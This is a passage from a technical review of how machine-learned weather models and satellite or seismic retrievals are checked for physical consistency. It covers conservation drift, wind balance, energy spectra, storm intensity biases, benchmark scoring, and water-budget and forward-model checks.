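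The difference between the forecast wind and the geostrophic wind should not be zero. Real winds depart from balance in storms, along fronts and where the jet stream speeds up or slows down. Exactly geostrophic winds hardly converge, so an atmosphere that had only such winds would have little rising air and little rain. The measure is therefore the model's typical imbalance minus the reference's:

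excess imbalance = RMSE(model wind − its geostrophic wind) − RMSE(reference wind − its geostrophic wind)

A positive value means that the forecast's winds don't match its pressure field, for example when a deep low has only light winds around it. A negative value may mean that the forecast is too smooth and lacks the sharp features where real air is out of balance.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* combines four balances into a score with a maximum of 1: geostrophic balance, hydrostatic balance, the link between temperature differences and the change of wind with height, and the rule that large-scale winds rotate much more than they converge. ERA5 itself scores only about 0.55, and the paper treats a score well above that as a sign of over-constrained dynamics. The 0.55 depends on how much imbalance the paper counts as severe, so only a score's distance from ERA5's is informative.

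Hydrostatic balance links temperature and height. Warm air takes up more room, so the distance between two pressure surfaces depends on the temperature of the air between them. For the layer between 850 and 500 hPa, the residual is

r = (Φ₅₀₀ − Φ₈₅₀) − R_d T̄ᵥ ln(850/500)

where R_d is the gas constant of dry air and T̄ᵥ is the layer's average temperature, with a small correction for humidity. At an average of 268 K, the layer should be about 4,160 m thick, and each extra degree should add 15.5 m. If a forecast warms the layer by 2 K without making it any thicker, the residual changes by the equivalent of 31 m.

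At the grid scale of a global model, the real atmosphere is very close to hydrostatic balance, but the measured residual is not zero. Testers usually know the temperature only at certain levels, so they average the temperatures at the top and bottom of each layer, which introduces an error whenever temperature does not change evenly between them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters*, calculated the typical residual over 12 layers of ERA5 for each day from 2000 to 2015. It ranged from 83 to 145 m²/s², equivalent to 8 to 15 m of height.

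This makes a residual below ERA5's hard to interpret. Kasteleyn and colleagues take it as a sign of smoothing, but they also attribute most of ERA5's residual to interpolation and the way observations enter the reanalysis, not to real storms. A model with a smaller residual might therefore not have smoothed out anything real. The amount of energy at small scales is more direct evidence of smoothing.

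### Energy at each scale

To calculate an energy spectrum, testers split the wind into waves of different lengths. For waves that fit k times around the globe, the kinetic energy is

E(k) = ½ Σ (|û|² + |v̂|²)

where û and v̂ are the strengths of the waves in the eastward and northward wind, and the sum covers all their orientations. The wavelength is roughly 40,000 km divided by k. In aircraft measurements, energy falls as k⁻³ for large weather systems and as k^(−5/3) for systems smaller than about 500 to 1,000 km. Halving the wavelength therefore cuts the energy to an eighth at large scales and to about a third at small ones.

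Effective resolution is the scale below which a forecast has lost too much of this energy. Testers divide the forecast's spectrum by the reference's:

R(k) = E(k) in the forecast / E(k) in the reference

Kasteleyn and colleagues define the effective resolution as the wavelength at which R falls below 0.5 and stays there for five consecutive values of k. A model with a 28 km grid may have an effective resolution of 1,000 km, in which case features smaller than 1,000 km are much too weak on its maps.

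The choice of 0.5 as the cut-off matters, because the effective resolution of ten-day forecasts from the model NeuralGCM is 315 km with a cut-off of 0.5 but 2,502 km with 0.9. The measure also does not penalize excess energy, so a forecast full of small-scale noise can get a perfect result. An alternative, the spectral residual, penalizes both too much and too little energy. It is the root-mean-square difference between the logarithms of the two spectra over all k.

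Neither measure depends on where the energy is. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) reports artificial patterns in GraphCast's surface winds that covered too small an area to show up in the spectrum.

### Responses to a changed input

Every check so far applies only to the output, so a model can pass them all and still respond wrongly when its input changes, as Selz and Craig found when they gave learned models almost identical starting states.

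Lehmann, Ozdemir and their team started the learned models Aurora and AIFS from real January weather but gave 1 June as the date. Within days, the forecasts moved towards a normal June. For these models, the date stands in for sunlight, so some warming is the right response. But snow, soil and sea stay in their winter state for much longer than a few days, so the change was probably far too fast. The experiment had no physics-based run for comparison, so the size of the error is unknown.

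The same team gave Aurora a picture of a cat as its starting state, and the model still went on to produce realistic weather. A tester who saw only the later maps might find nothing wrong with them.

### When a leak matters

Kasteleyn and colleagues found that GraphCast's ten-day forecasts lose 0.0031% of their dry air a day. The atmosphere contains about 5.13 × 10¹⁸ kg of dry air, or roughly 10,060 kg above each square metre of the Earth's surface, which exerts a pressure of about 986 hPa. Over ten days, the loss reaches 0.031%, which lowers the pressure of the dry air by about 0.3 hPa.

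After two days the loss is only 0.06 hPa, about the change in pressure from climbing half a metre. A passing storm can change the pressure by 20 hPa or more, so users of a two-day forecast wouldn't notice the loss. But if it continued at the same rate for a year, the average pressure would fall by 11 hPa, and a ten-year climate run would be useless without a correction.

Energy leaks become serious even sooner. A drift of 0.01% a day amounts to about 3 W/m² over the Earth's surface. If nothing offset it, the whole atmosphere would warm or cool by about a quarter of a degree in ten days. The real energy imbalance behind global warming is only about 1 W/m², so a leak of this size would obscure it.

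Errors in the balance between variables can matter on the first day of a forecast. If the forecast gives a storm the right central pressure but winds too weak for that pressure, people will prepare for less damage than the storm can do.

In long runs, a growing imbalance can also give warning of a breakdown. Wang, Zhang and their team started 20 runs of the learned model FourCastNet 3, five on each of four dates in 2021, and continued them for up to two years. Every run eventually produced meaningless numbers. In each one, the hydrostatic residual had risen above the highest value in the ERA5 sample at least 58 days earlier, and typically 66. When the residual crossed that threshold, the median difference from ERA5 in global average temperature near the ground was only +0.06 K. Because all 20 runs failed, they provide no estimate of how often the warning would be a false alarm. In ten of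 them, the residual dropped back below the threshold for a while.

### A reference that breaks the law

Several of these checks use ERA5 as the standard, but ERA5 does not conserve mass or energy exactly. Each time the reanalysis takes in new observations, it shifts the temperature, humidity and wind towards them, which adds or removes heat and water without any physical flow. The weather model behind ERA5 also simplifies some physics, such as by replacing rain that leaves the air with an equal mass of dry air.

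From 2001 to 2020, ERA5's global energy budget had an average error of about 2.4 W/m², mostly because its water budget does not close. *Consistency and Homogeneity of Atmospheric Energy, Moisture, and Mass Budgets in ERA5* (2021) found ERA5's budgets clearly better than those of the previous reanalysis, ERA-Interim, but also found artificial shifts over time in precipitation, evaporation and the transport of energy from ocean to land, especially in the late 1990s. Those years are in the training data of most learned weather models. ECMWF provides a separate dataset for budget studies, which corrects the winds at every time step to make them consistent with the mass of the air.

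A model can match its training data perfectly and still violate conservation of energy. Sha and colleagues trained a version of the learned model FuXi without physical constraints. Its energy residuals were on the order of 10¹⁶ W, or 20 W/m², roughly the same size as those of the ERA5 reanalysis over similarly short periods. In ERA5, the changes in stored energy varied around zero, so they largely cancelled over time, but in FuXi they were shifted to one side. Errors that are harmless in a reanalysis, where new observations keep correcting them, can therefore be harmful in a long forecast that has no such correction.

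For dry air, the target is zero drift, even if ERA5 drifts. For water and energy, the best test uses the model's own flows, and the target is again zero. If those flows are missing, comparing the model with ERA5's trend is a reasonable substitute, but a model that conserved energy perfectly could appear to drift because ERA5 does.

Kasteleyn and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference matters by repeating their checks with ECMWF's operational analysis instead of ERA5. GraphCast's excess water drift over ten days was 0.18% a day with either reference. But the spectral residual of ECMWF's own physics-based forecast after 12 hours fell from 0.71 to 0.05, because the operational analysis contains more fine detail than ERA5. Results for ten-day budgets therefore seem fairly robust to the choice of reference, but a spectrum should be compared with more than one.

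### Consistency is not accuracy

Physically consistent maps can be worthless as a forecast. Suppose a forecaster ignores today's weather and issues ERA5's maps for the same calendar dates in a randomly chosen past year. These maps would do well in every check that uses only the outputs, because they have realistic storms, winds that fit the pressure pattern and budgets as good as ERA5's. But their mean squared error is about twice that of the long-term average for the date, which itself has no forecast skill. That average would fail the check on energy spectra, because averaging over many years removes the storms.

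Conversely, a forecast can have a low error even though its budget leaks. If a ten-day forecast of surface pressure has a typical error of 6 hPa, and a leak shifts every value by another 0.3 hPa, the error rises only to about 6.01 hPa, which would hardly affect a ranking by accuracy. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* compared ten models and found that the learned models FuXi and FengWu had competitive errors for the height of the 500 hPa surface at several lead times, even though the kinetic energy in their forecasts drifted severely. The broad weather pattern dominates the height error, while most of the energy drift, according to the paper, is at smaller scales.

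Kasteleyn and colleagues looked for a general link between accuracy and consistency in a year of daily forecasts from the learned model Pangu-Weather. They compared eight physical measures with two ordinary error measures at three lead times. In 46 of the 48 comparisons, one quantity explained less than a tenth of the variation in the other, and the highest share was 21%. Physical checks therefore add information about an individual forecast. But the study compared forecasts from a single model, so it does not show whether more accurate models also tend to be more consistent.

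## What physical checks of weather models have found

### Early tests of Pangu-Weather

An early critique by an ECMWF scientist, *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023), compared forecasts from Pangu-Weather, Huawei's learned model, with ERA5 and with ECMWF's physics-based forecast. The forecasts started every three days from October 2018 to March 2019. The physics-based forecast kept roughly the same energy at each scale, no matter how far ahead it predicted. Pangu-Weather had too little energy at scales below about 500 to 700 km, although its grid points are only about 28 km apart. Most of the loss came in the first 24 hours.

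Five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather underestimated the strength of Typhoon Doksuri, which hit the Philippines, Taiwan and China in July 2023, by more than the physics-based forecast did. Pangu-Weather predicted a central pressure of 986 hPa and the physics-based forecast predicted 957 hPa. The actual pressure was 944 hPa.

Bonavita tested whether Pangu-Weather's forecasts are blurred because the network predicts an average of the possible outcomes, and found that they did not match the mean of ECMWF's ensemble. After 12 to 24 hours, Pangu-Weather had already lost much of its fine detail, while the ensemble mean still had nearly all of it. This early blur is hard to explain as averaging, since a one-day forecast has little uncertainty to average over. After five days, Pangu-Weather had more energy than the ensemble mean at the scale of ordinary highs and lows. This later difference makes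 sense because Pangu-Weather reaches five days by applying a 24-hour network five times, and its training never scored it on anything longer than 24 hours.

Bonavita also found that Pangu-Weather's winds followed the pressure pattern too closely. The part of the wind that departs from geostrophic balance was too weak relative to the balanced part. This result came from only three days in September 2023, and blurring may explain it. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) point out that unbalanced winds occur mostly at small scales, so any blurred forecast will look too well balanced. When they smoothed ERA5 to have the same energy at each scale as GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, a learned model with a coarser grid, most of the difference in balance disappeared. They tested single steps of 6 or 24 hours and did not include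 Pangu-Weather, but in short forecasts, at least, the blur and the excess balance are probably the same fault.

### Five models over ten days

Kasteleyn and colleagues applied their checks to ten-day forecasts from every day of 2020 by three fully learned models, as well as ECMWF's physics-based HRES and NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network. The table gives the results at 240 hours. Water drift is relative to ERA5, and the last column shows how much further the winds are from geostrophic balance than ERA5's.

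| Model | Dry-air drift (% a day) | Water drift (% a day) | Effective resolution (km) | Excess imbalance (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | +0.0003 | −0.10 | 112 | +0.17 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.0001 | +0.02 | 315 | −0.50 |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.27 | 505 | +1.76 |
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.18 | 1,127 | +2.08 |
| FuXi | – | – | 3,128 | +28.79 |

An average column of air holds about 25 mm of water. Over ten days, Pangu-Weather loses about 0.7 mm of it compared with ERA5, and GraphCast gains nearly 0.5 mm. HRES, a physics-based model, also leaks about 0.25 mm. Its energy drifts by −0.010% a day, compared with −0.002% for GraphCast and −0.018% for Pangu-Weather, so a physics-based model does not always conserve better than a machine-learned one. Kasteleyn and colleagues explain that weather services tune forecasts like HRES for accuracy over several days, not for long-term budgets.

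GraphCast's effective resolution worsened from 320 km at 12 hours to 870 km at five days and 1,127 km at ten. A sensitivity check in the same paper gives 1,251 km at ten days for the same settings, so these figures are perhaps accurate to within 10%. Pangu-Weather's effective resolution worsened from 269 km to 486 km by day five, then barely changed, reaching 505 km at day ten, much as Bonavita had found. HRES and NeuralGCM stayed at the best value their grids allow, but NeuralGCM's grid is coarser than Pangu-Weather's, so Pangu-Weather resolved finer features than NeuralGCM at 12 hours.

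FuXi's winds had too little energy over a wide range of scales and too much at the finest ones. Kasteleyn and colleagues think the excess may be noise from grid point to grid point. Such noise could also explain much of FuXi's imbalance of 28.79 m/s. At 45° latitude, a false height difference of 1 m in a pressure surface between points 28 km apart implies a geostrophic wind of about 3.4 m/s. The imbalance is a sign that something is badly wrong, but it does not mean that the winds in FuXi's storms are 29 m/s too strong or too weak.

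### Scores that depend on the reference

NeuralGCM's dry-air result is the best in the table, but it is also the table's least trustworthy figure. The forecast archive contained no surface pressure for NeuralGCM, so Kasteleyn and colleagues used ERA5's. Water vapour makes up only about 0.25% of the mass that this pressure represents, so nearly all of the dry-air mass attributed to NeuralGCM comes from ERA5.

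A second set of results in the paper confirms this. When Kasteleyn and colleagues replaced ERA5 with ECMWF's operational analysis as the reference, NeuralGCM's drift over the first 12 hours changed from −0.0034% to −0.0018% a day. The drifts of HRES, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast did not change, because those models supply their own pressure.

The paper supports the substitution with a test on HRES, whose drift over ten days was 0.0003% a day with its own surface pressure and 0.0002% with the reference's. But HRES drifts very little to begin with, so the test could not show whether the substitution masks a larger drift. The same test on GraphCast would have been more informative. NeuralGCM's water and energy results are more reliable, because surface pressure only sets the bottom of the column in those sums. Its water drift is about a tenth of GraphCast's.

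The choice of reference also affected which models scored best on lapse rate, the rate at which temperature falls with height. Each score is the distance between the model's distribution of lapse rates and the reference's, so 0 is perfect. Measured against ERA5 at ten days, Pangu-Weather (0.0012) and NeuralGCM (0.0014) did better than HRES (0.0025). HRES did better than the learned models when the reference was ECMWF's operational analysis. Kasteleyn and colleagues call the original, ERA5-based ranking an artefact.

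The water check cannot show whether GraphCast's extra water comes from too much evaporation or too little rain, because it does not have precipitation and evaporation data for every model.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* supports the result on blur with a wider comparison of ten learned models, run from 30 start dates across all four seasons. Every architecture trained on squared error lost energy at small scales, which is consistent with GraphCast recovering that energy under a different loss.

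### Storms on the right track with weak winds

Global averages can hide errors in forecasts of the storms that people care about. *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,008 cyclones from October 2023 to March 2024. It compared daily ten-day forecasts from seven learned models, including AIFS, Aurora and GraphCast, with ECMWF's physics-based forecast. A tracking program located each storm by its rotation, and a forecast storm counted as a match only if it stayed within 4° of the real one for the first four positions.

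The learned models found 63–71% of the cyclones, compared with 70% for the physics-based forecast, and tracked them about as accurately. Aurora and FengWu also forecast fewer storms that never occurred. But unlike the physics-based forecast, the learned models made lows too shallow by more than 5 hPa at ten days, and made peak winds near the ground too weak even at short lead times.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the learned models. They started from ERA5, while the physics-based forecast started from ECMWF's sharper operational analysis, which was also used as the ground truth. This probably explains some of the missing wind on the first day. It is less likely to explain the pressure error at day ten, but that error was measured on the fewest storms. Matched cases fell from over 3,000 on day two to under 500 by day seven.

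At ECMWF, Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in the centre's own model, AIFS, in *Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts*. In forecasts of storms Eowyn (January 2025) and Amy (October 2025), AIFS placed the storms and their main fronts well but smoothed the fronts, the tight centres of rotation and the strongest winds. The version trained as an ensemble was more realistic but still fell short. AIFS had an advantage in long spells of calm winter high pressure, when it predicted temperature better than before and physics-based forecasts have persistent biases.

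Tropical cyclones need a different test of balance. When air circles 50 km from the centre at 40 m/s, the outward force from its turning is about 16 times the effect of the Earth's rotation at 20° latitude, so the geostrophic formula is useless there. Gradient wind balance includes both effects. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes how Yanmo Weng, Avantika Gori and their team applied this test to Pangu-Weather and Aurora. They simulated about 200 storms from 2020 to 2025 in the North Atlantic and western North Pacific, all outside the models' training periods.

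Aurora and Pangu-Weather both predicted the storms' tracks and landfalls well. Aurora's storm strengths were close to ERA5's, while Pangu-Weather had larger errors for the strongest storms. But near the centre, the winds often did not fit the pressure, and both models made the inner core too large, especially in strong storms. Gori notes that such winds can look realistic on a map. Storm surge estimates based on them could be wrong even if the predicted track were perfect.

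Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana (2026), in *Does AI Learn Physics?*, tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and FourCastNet in every tropical basin and found more favourable results. Average track errors were below 200 km four days ahead, and the storms had the right general structure, with a warm core and air converging near the surface. The models always underestimated maximum winds. These findings are compatible with the Rice study, because a storm can have the right general structure even if its winds and pressures don't match in detail near the centre.

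ERA5 limits both results, because it too underestimates the strongest storms.

### Newer models in extreme weather

The learned models in Kasteleyn and colleagues' study date from 2022 to 2024. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) include the more recent FourCastNet 3 in *ExtremePhysBench*. They chose 820 heatwaves, cold spells, rain events and landfalling tropical cyclones from 2022 to 2025 before running any model, then scored 6,317 forecasts of these events. For each forecast, they calculated up to 15 physical quantities, such as the moisture carried by the wind, from both the forecast and ERA5.

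The error E in each quantity becomes a score of 100 × exp(−(E/S)²), where S is a fixed tolerance. A perfect match scores 100, and an error equal to the tolerance scores 37. The table compares six learned models with GFS, the physics-based model of the US weather service. The "overall" column uses only the ten quantities that apply to every type of event.

| Model | Overall | Heat | Cold | Rain | Tropical cyclones |
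|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FengWu | 46.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 34.8 | 57.8 |
| Aurora | 42.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 | 29.8 | 62.1 |
| GraphCast | 42.4 | 56.2 | 37.6 | 32.0 | 60.9 |
| Pangu-Weather | 42.1 | 55.6 | 34.9 | 31.3 | 58.4 |
| SFNO | 38.0 | 50.7 | 31.0 | 27.0 | 58.6 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 35.5 | 45.1 | 28.7 | 23.5 | 54.4 |
| GFS | 26.8 | 35.2 | 22.9 | 18.2 | 41.7 |

GFS, the only physics-based model, surprisingly scored lowest on the physics test, partly because the learned models started from ERA5 and GFS did not. When Wang and colleagues scored GFS against its own analyses, its overall score rose to 30.3 and its cyclone score to about 50, but both were still the lowest.

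The scoring probably matters more. For heat, cold and rain, it compares the quantities place by place, so the double penalty applies too and favours blurred forecasts. This may also lower FourCastNet 3's scores, because its developers trained it to produce ensembles, and each run contains random detail. The scores therefore measure how accurately a model predicts ERA5's physical patterns, and are weak evidence on whether its output obeys physical laws. Model rankings on the benchmark correlate at 0.89 with rankings by ordinary error.

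That correlation drops to 0.70 for tropical cyclones, where Wang and colleagues align the storm centres before comparing them. In Tropical Cyclone Meari, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast differed by at most 10% on each of 15 ordinary error measures, yet their physics scores were 9.5 points apart. FengWu has the highest overall score but the lowest of the six learned models for realistic circulation around cyclone centres, at 69.7 against Aurora's 87.2, so its overall score is a poor reason to choose it for hurricane forecasts.

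None of the studies described here tested WeatherNext 2. The best evidence on the physical consistency of the newest ensembles is still the work on noise in GenCast and AIFS-ENS.

### Warmer climates and corrected inputs

A model that has learned general physical rules should also forecast well in a climate it was not trained on. Amiramjadi, Roth and Nowack (2026), in *Architectural Sensitivity of AI Weather Prediction Models*, started NeuralGCM, GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast from atmospheric conditions in 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049, and ran them for up to ten days. They compared each model's drift with the temperature difference between the climates. If a forecast started in 2049 reverses some of that difference, it is drifting back towards the present climate.

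GraphCast's 2049 forecasts cooled towards the climate of its training data, mostly over the land-heavy Northern Hemisphere and most strongly from June to August. GenCast instead became too warm over the southern oceans, which a simple drift towards the training data cannot explain. By day ten, it had lost nearly all its skill in the 2049 case. AIFS and NeuralGCM were the most stable. All four models did worst near the ground and in the stratosphere, and the errors were largest near the poles.

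The 2049 states came from a climate model, so they differ from the training data in more than temperature. Some of the drift may come from the climate model's quirks. The 1955 states avoid this problem because they came from ERA5, but they test a colder climate.

*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) tested whether correcting one variable in a weather model improves the others. During a 60-day run, the researchers gave each of four models perfect values for temperature, wind or pressure. These variables are linked in the real atmosphere, so correct temperatures should gradually lead to better winds. The two general-purpose foundation models, Aurora and Prithvi WxC, spread the correction sensibly to other variables, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed that this mostly fails. FourCastNet and GraphCast are built differently, and behaviour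 varied widely across the four. This is good evidence that some networks have learned real links between variables, beyond producing plausible maps.

### Do the models follow laws of their own?

All these tests compare the models with standard physics. In *The physics of AI weather models*, Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) ask whether the models might be solving physical equations other than the standard ones.

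A network stores a long list of numbers at each point of its internal mesh. Craig and colleagues treat each list as the position of a particle in a space with one dimension per number. Each layer of the network moves every particle a little, depending on where the others are. The researchers suggest that the particles move towards the lowest value of some learned quantity, similar to the free energy in thermodynamics, and that their final arrangement is the forecast. The layers all run within a single forecast step, so they do not correspond to the passing of time in the weather.

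Learned weather models resemble one another. Their errors in five-day forecasts correlate more closely with each other than with those of physics-based models. Slides by Craig and colleagues also give preliminary results on the models' internal representations, using a measure that is close to 1 if two models place the same pairs of atmospheric states near each other. GraphCast and Aurora, which have very different designs, scored about 0.5 in the mid-latitudes in winter and 0.8 in the tropics, while comparisons of language and image models typically give 0.06 to 0.22.

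The other evidence is the order in which a forecast takes shape. Downhill movement should begin with large steps and end with small ones, and Craig and colleagues expect the large steps to change the largest weather patterns. Beylich and colleagues, from the same group, checked this by converting the internal numbers after each layer into a weather map. The typical wavelength of GraphCast's changes to the 500 hPa height field shrank from about 3,100 km at the start to about 560 km at the end. Aurora and ArchesWeather also moved from larger to smaller scales, though Aurora jumped back to larger ones partway through. Large-scale winds were mostly close to geostrophic balance from the earliest layers, so the networks do not simply add balance as a late correction.

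This evidence fits the proposal, but it also fits other explanations. Both models were trained on ERA5, which could make their internal numbers similar without any shared law. Models that start from the same states can also share errors. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* found that about half the error variance was common to its ten models after one day and about 60% after five, but all ten had started from ERA5. Beylich and colleagues note that most of the atmosphere's variability is at large scales, so any network trained to reduce error would be expected to fix those first, which could explain the order of the changes. The alignment figures come from single locations in one month, and the slides label the step to downhill movement "not rigorous". Nobody has yet written down the quantity that the networks are supposed to minimize.

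*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) instead attributes the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast motions. Networks trained to run the weather backwards estimated earlier states with real skill, though less accurately than they predicted the future. This seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics, because friction and mixing should erase the information needed to recover the past. The paper attributes this ability to the same gap in the data. In tests ranging from a simple chaotic system to Pangu-Weather, using data with more of those motions made the networks behave more like physics-based models but made their forecasts less accurate.

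Both accounts could be partly right, since an atmosphere without its small, fast motions might follow simpler laws of its own. To tell them apart, researchers could compare the internal numbers of models trained on different data. The resemblance should persist if a shared law explains it and weaken if ERA5 does.

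## Physical checks on satellite products and images of the subsurface

Testers can check a weather forecast by comparing one step with the next, because stored water and energy change only through known flows. This check does not work for a map of leaf area or a model of underground rock, which describes a single moment. Testers can instead compare the map or model with the measurement it came from or with separate estimates of related quantities. They can also compare a sharpened image with the original coarse pixels.

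### Simulating the satellite's measurement

Radiative-transfer models, a type of forward model used in physics-based retrieval, calculate how light travels through air, leaves and soil. *From Physics to Foundation Models* (2025), a review of satellite retrieval, describes several. PROSAIL combines a model of single leaves with a model of the whole canopy, DART simulates complex forests in three dimensions, and 6S and MODTRAN simulate how light travels through the atmosphere.

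For a forward check, a tester puts the retrieved state x̂ into such a model f and compares the result with the measurement y. The state passes if

|f(x̂) − y| < ε

where ε is the largest error that the tester expects from noise. If it fails, the retrieved state is wrong, the radiative-transfer model is wrong or the noise is larger than assumed.

Very different surfaces can pass the same physical check. Suppose a canopy has a leaf area index of L, meaning L square metres of leaves above each square metre of ground, and the soil has a reflectance of s. In a much simplified model, the red reflectance is 0.03 + (s − 0.03)e^(−L).

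| Leaf area index | Soil reflectance | Simulated red reflectance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.056 |
| 2.15 | 0.25 | 0.056 |
| 4.00 | 0.10 | 0.031 |
| 6.00 | 0.10 | 0.030 |

A sparse crop on dark soil gives the same signal as one with twice the leaves on bright soil. A near-infrared band could help separate them. The signals from two dense canopies differ by only 0.001 when one has a third fewer leaves than the other. That difference is usually less than the measurement error, so a network could miss a third of the leaves and still pass the physical check.

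*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on accuracy from this ambiguity. If two states both fit a measurement, any single estimate must be wrong for at least one of them by at least half the distance between them. For the first two canopies in the table, this minimum error is almost 0.6 units of leaf area. A better network cannot remove the limit, because it depends on the measurement, its noise and the range of states that could occur.

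They demonstrated the problem on brain scans, where a computer also reconstructs a state from incomplete measurements. They removed the part of a cyst that the scanner would detect and pasted the rest into a healthy scan. The cyst still looked realistic, but the network's reconstruction left it out. A larger mass lost its shape under the same procedure, so it was harder to hide. They also made 2,000 pairs of scans that differed in the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, and kept the 1,686 pairs that met their tests for similar measurements and consistent reconstructions. The network's larger error in each pair had the same order of magnitude as the difference between the two scans.

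A forward check also misses errors caused by its forward model if the retrieval used the same model. For example, the carbon dioxide network that AlphaGalileo describes imitates a physics-based retrieval. Simulating the spectrum from the network's output with that retrieval's forward model would reveal where the network had imitated the retrieval badly, but not errors that the forward model had caused in the retrieval itself.

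Radiative-transfer models can be slow, so some researchers train networks called emulators to imitate them. *A Variational Latent-Space Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Spectral Image Emulation* (2026) tested emulators by using their simulated images to estimate chlorophyll and leaf area. Three neural emulators gave estimates close to those from the reference simulations, with errors mainly at the edges of fields. A fourth, which combined a Gaussian process with a learned decoder, produced larger errors, even though several of the emulators scored well on the spectra. Anyone using an emulator in a forward check therefore needs to test it on the quantity being retrieved as well as on the spectrum.

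### Rock models that reproduce the recorded waves

Seismic surveys send waves into the ground and record the echoes. In full waveform inversion, a computer adjusts a map of wave speed in the rock until simulated waves match the recorded ones. The method therefore includes a forward check, but more than one map can match the same recordings.

A vertical echo takes one second to return from the bottom of a layer 1,000 m thick with a wave speed of 2,000 m/s, or of a layer 1,500 m thick with a wave speed of 3,000 m/s. A receiver 2,000 m from the source can distinguish the two layers, because their echoes arrive there after 1.41 and 1.20 seconds. More receivers rule out more rock models, but the waves carry little information about layers much thinner than their wavelength, which is 100 m for a 30 Hz wave at 3,000 m/s.

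Learned methods fill in fine subsurface detail from examples. *DiffusionInv* (2025) combines full waveform inversion with a diffusion model trained to generate plausible geology. It produces a range of subsurface models that fit the recorded seismic waves, and uses the differences among them as a measure of uncertainty. In numerical tests, it recovered finer detail than conventional inversion.

The probability of a rock model m given the recorded waves d follows from Bayes' rule:

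p(m | d) ∝ p(d | m) × p(m)

The first factor on the right is how well a rock model explains the recorded waves, and the second is how plausible that rock model was beforehand. Suppose two rock models explain the waves equally well, but the diffusion model's training examples make one 19 times as probable as the other beforehand. The method will then give them probabilities of 95% and 5%, a difference that comes entirely from the training examples and not from the recorded waves.

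The stated uncertainty is therefore only as reliable as the training examples. If they contain no thin gas layers, the sampled rock models may all omit a real one and still agree with each other and fit the seismic data. Iagaru and colleagues make the same point about generative models in general, and add that unrealistic samples can also make the spread misleading. A geophysicist can test for this by repeating the inversion with a diffusion model trained on different geology. If a feature changes but the fit stays equally good, that feature comes more from the training examples than from the seismic data.

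### Balancing the water in a river basin

Separate satellite products can be tested against one another because water must go somewhere. For a river basin,

residual = rainfall − evaporation − runoff − change in stored water

The stored water includes snow, soil moisture, lakes and groundwater. The GRACE satellites measure changes in this storage over large areas by detecting the resulting changes in gravity. Suppose the products give the following values for one month, in millimetres averaged over the basin.

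| Term | Estimate | Standard deviation of its error |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 120 | 8 |
| Evaporation | 80 | 10 |
| Runoff | 25 | 3 |
| Change in stored water | +5 | 7 |
| **Residual** | **+10** | **15** |

If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the residual is the square root of the sum of their variances, or about 15 mm, so a single residual of 10 mm is unremarkable. If the errors are also independent from month to month, the standard deviation of a twelve-month mean is only 4.3 mm. A mean residual of 10 mm would then probably mean that at least one product is biased or has an understated uncertainty.

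The water-balance residual does not identify which product is wrong. A residual of 10 mm could mean that rainfall is 10 mm too high, or that any one of the other three terms is 10 mm too low. The products can also be wrong when the residual is zero, for example if rainfall and evaporation are both 15 mm too high.

In *How well are we able to close the water budget at the global scale?* (2022), Lehmann, Vishwakarma and Bamber calculated changes in stored water from more than 1,600 combinations of rainfall, evaporation and runoff products, then compared the results with GRACE measurements. They did this for 189 river basins covering more than 90% of the continental land area. In 99% of basins, the calculated changes matched GRACE's measurements better than GRACE's own long-term average did. The share fell to 62% when the benchmark was GRACE's average for each calendar month, which already includes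 the seasonal cycle. Some of the good results came from poor products whose errors cancelled.

The check needs an uncertainty estimate for every term, and learned products often lack one. Gou and colleagues give an example of a learned model for each of the four terms, but only the water storage model comes with an uncertainty estimate. The products must also be independent. *ET-WB* (2023) estimates evaporation from the water balance, so combining it with the same rainfall, runoff and storage data would close the budget automatically. Adjusting the estimates to make the budget close also makes the check uninformative.

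Researchers sometimes use the balance to estimate a quantity that satellites cannot observe directly. Gou and colleagues mention groundwater, which can be calculated by combining several other satellite products. Any error in those products then appears as a gain or loss of groundwater, and no residual remains for detecting it.

Local errors can cancel out in a basin total, as they can in the global totals for weather models. A basin total therefore cannot test the detail within a basin, which *D-SHIFT* (2026) uses a generative network to transfer from monthly GRACE maps to daily ones.

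### Averaging a sharpened image back to its pixels

Several super-resolution networks turn each 10 m pixel in Sentinel-2's sharpest bands into sixteen 2.5 m pixels. The basic test is to blur the sharpened image and shrink it back to 10 m pixels, then compare its reflectance with the satellite's measurement.

Suppose the original pixel has a reflectance of 0.20. All sixteen new pixels could have that value, or eight could be dark roof at 0.10 and eight bright concrete at 0.30, with the roof on either side. Every version averages 0.20, so the original measurement cannot determine the sixteen values.

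Some networks pass this test automatically. The European Space Agency (ESA) describes a final layer that keeps the broad patterns of the original image, takes only the fine detail from the network, and prevents negative reflectance. Shrinking the result gives back the original pixels exactly. This protects users who need a field's average reflectance, but it provides no evidence that the new field boundaries exist.

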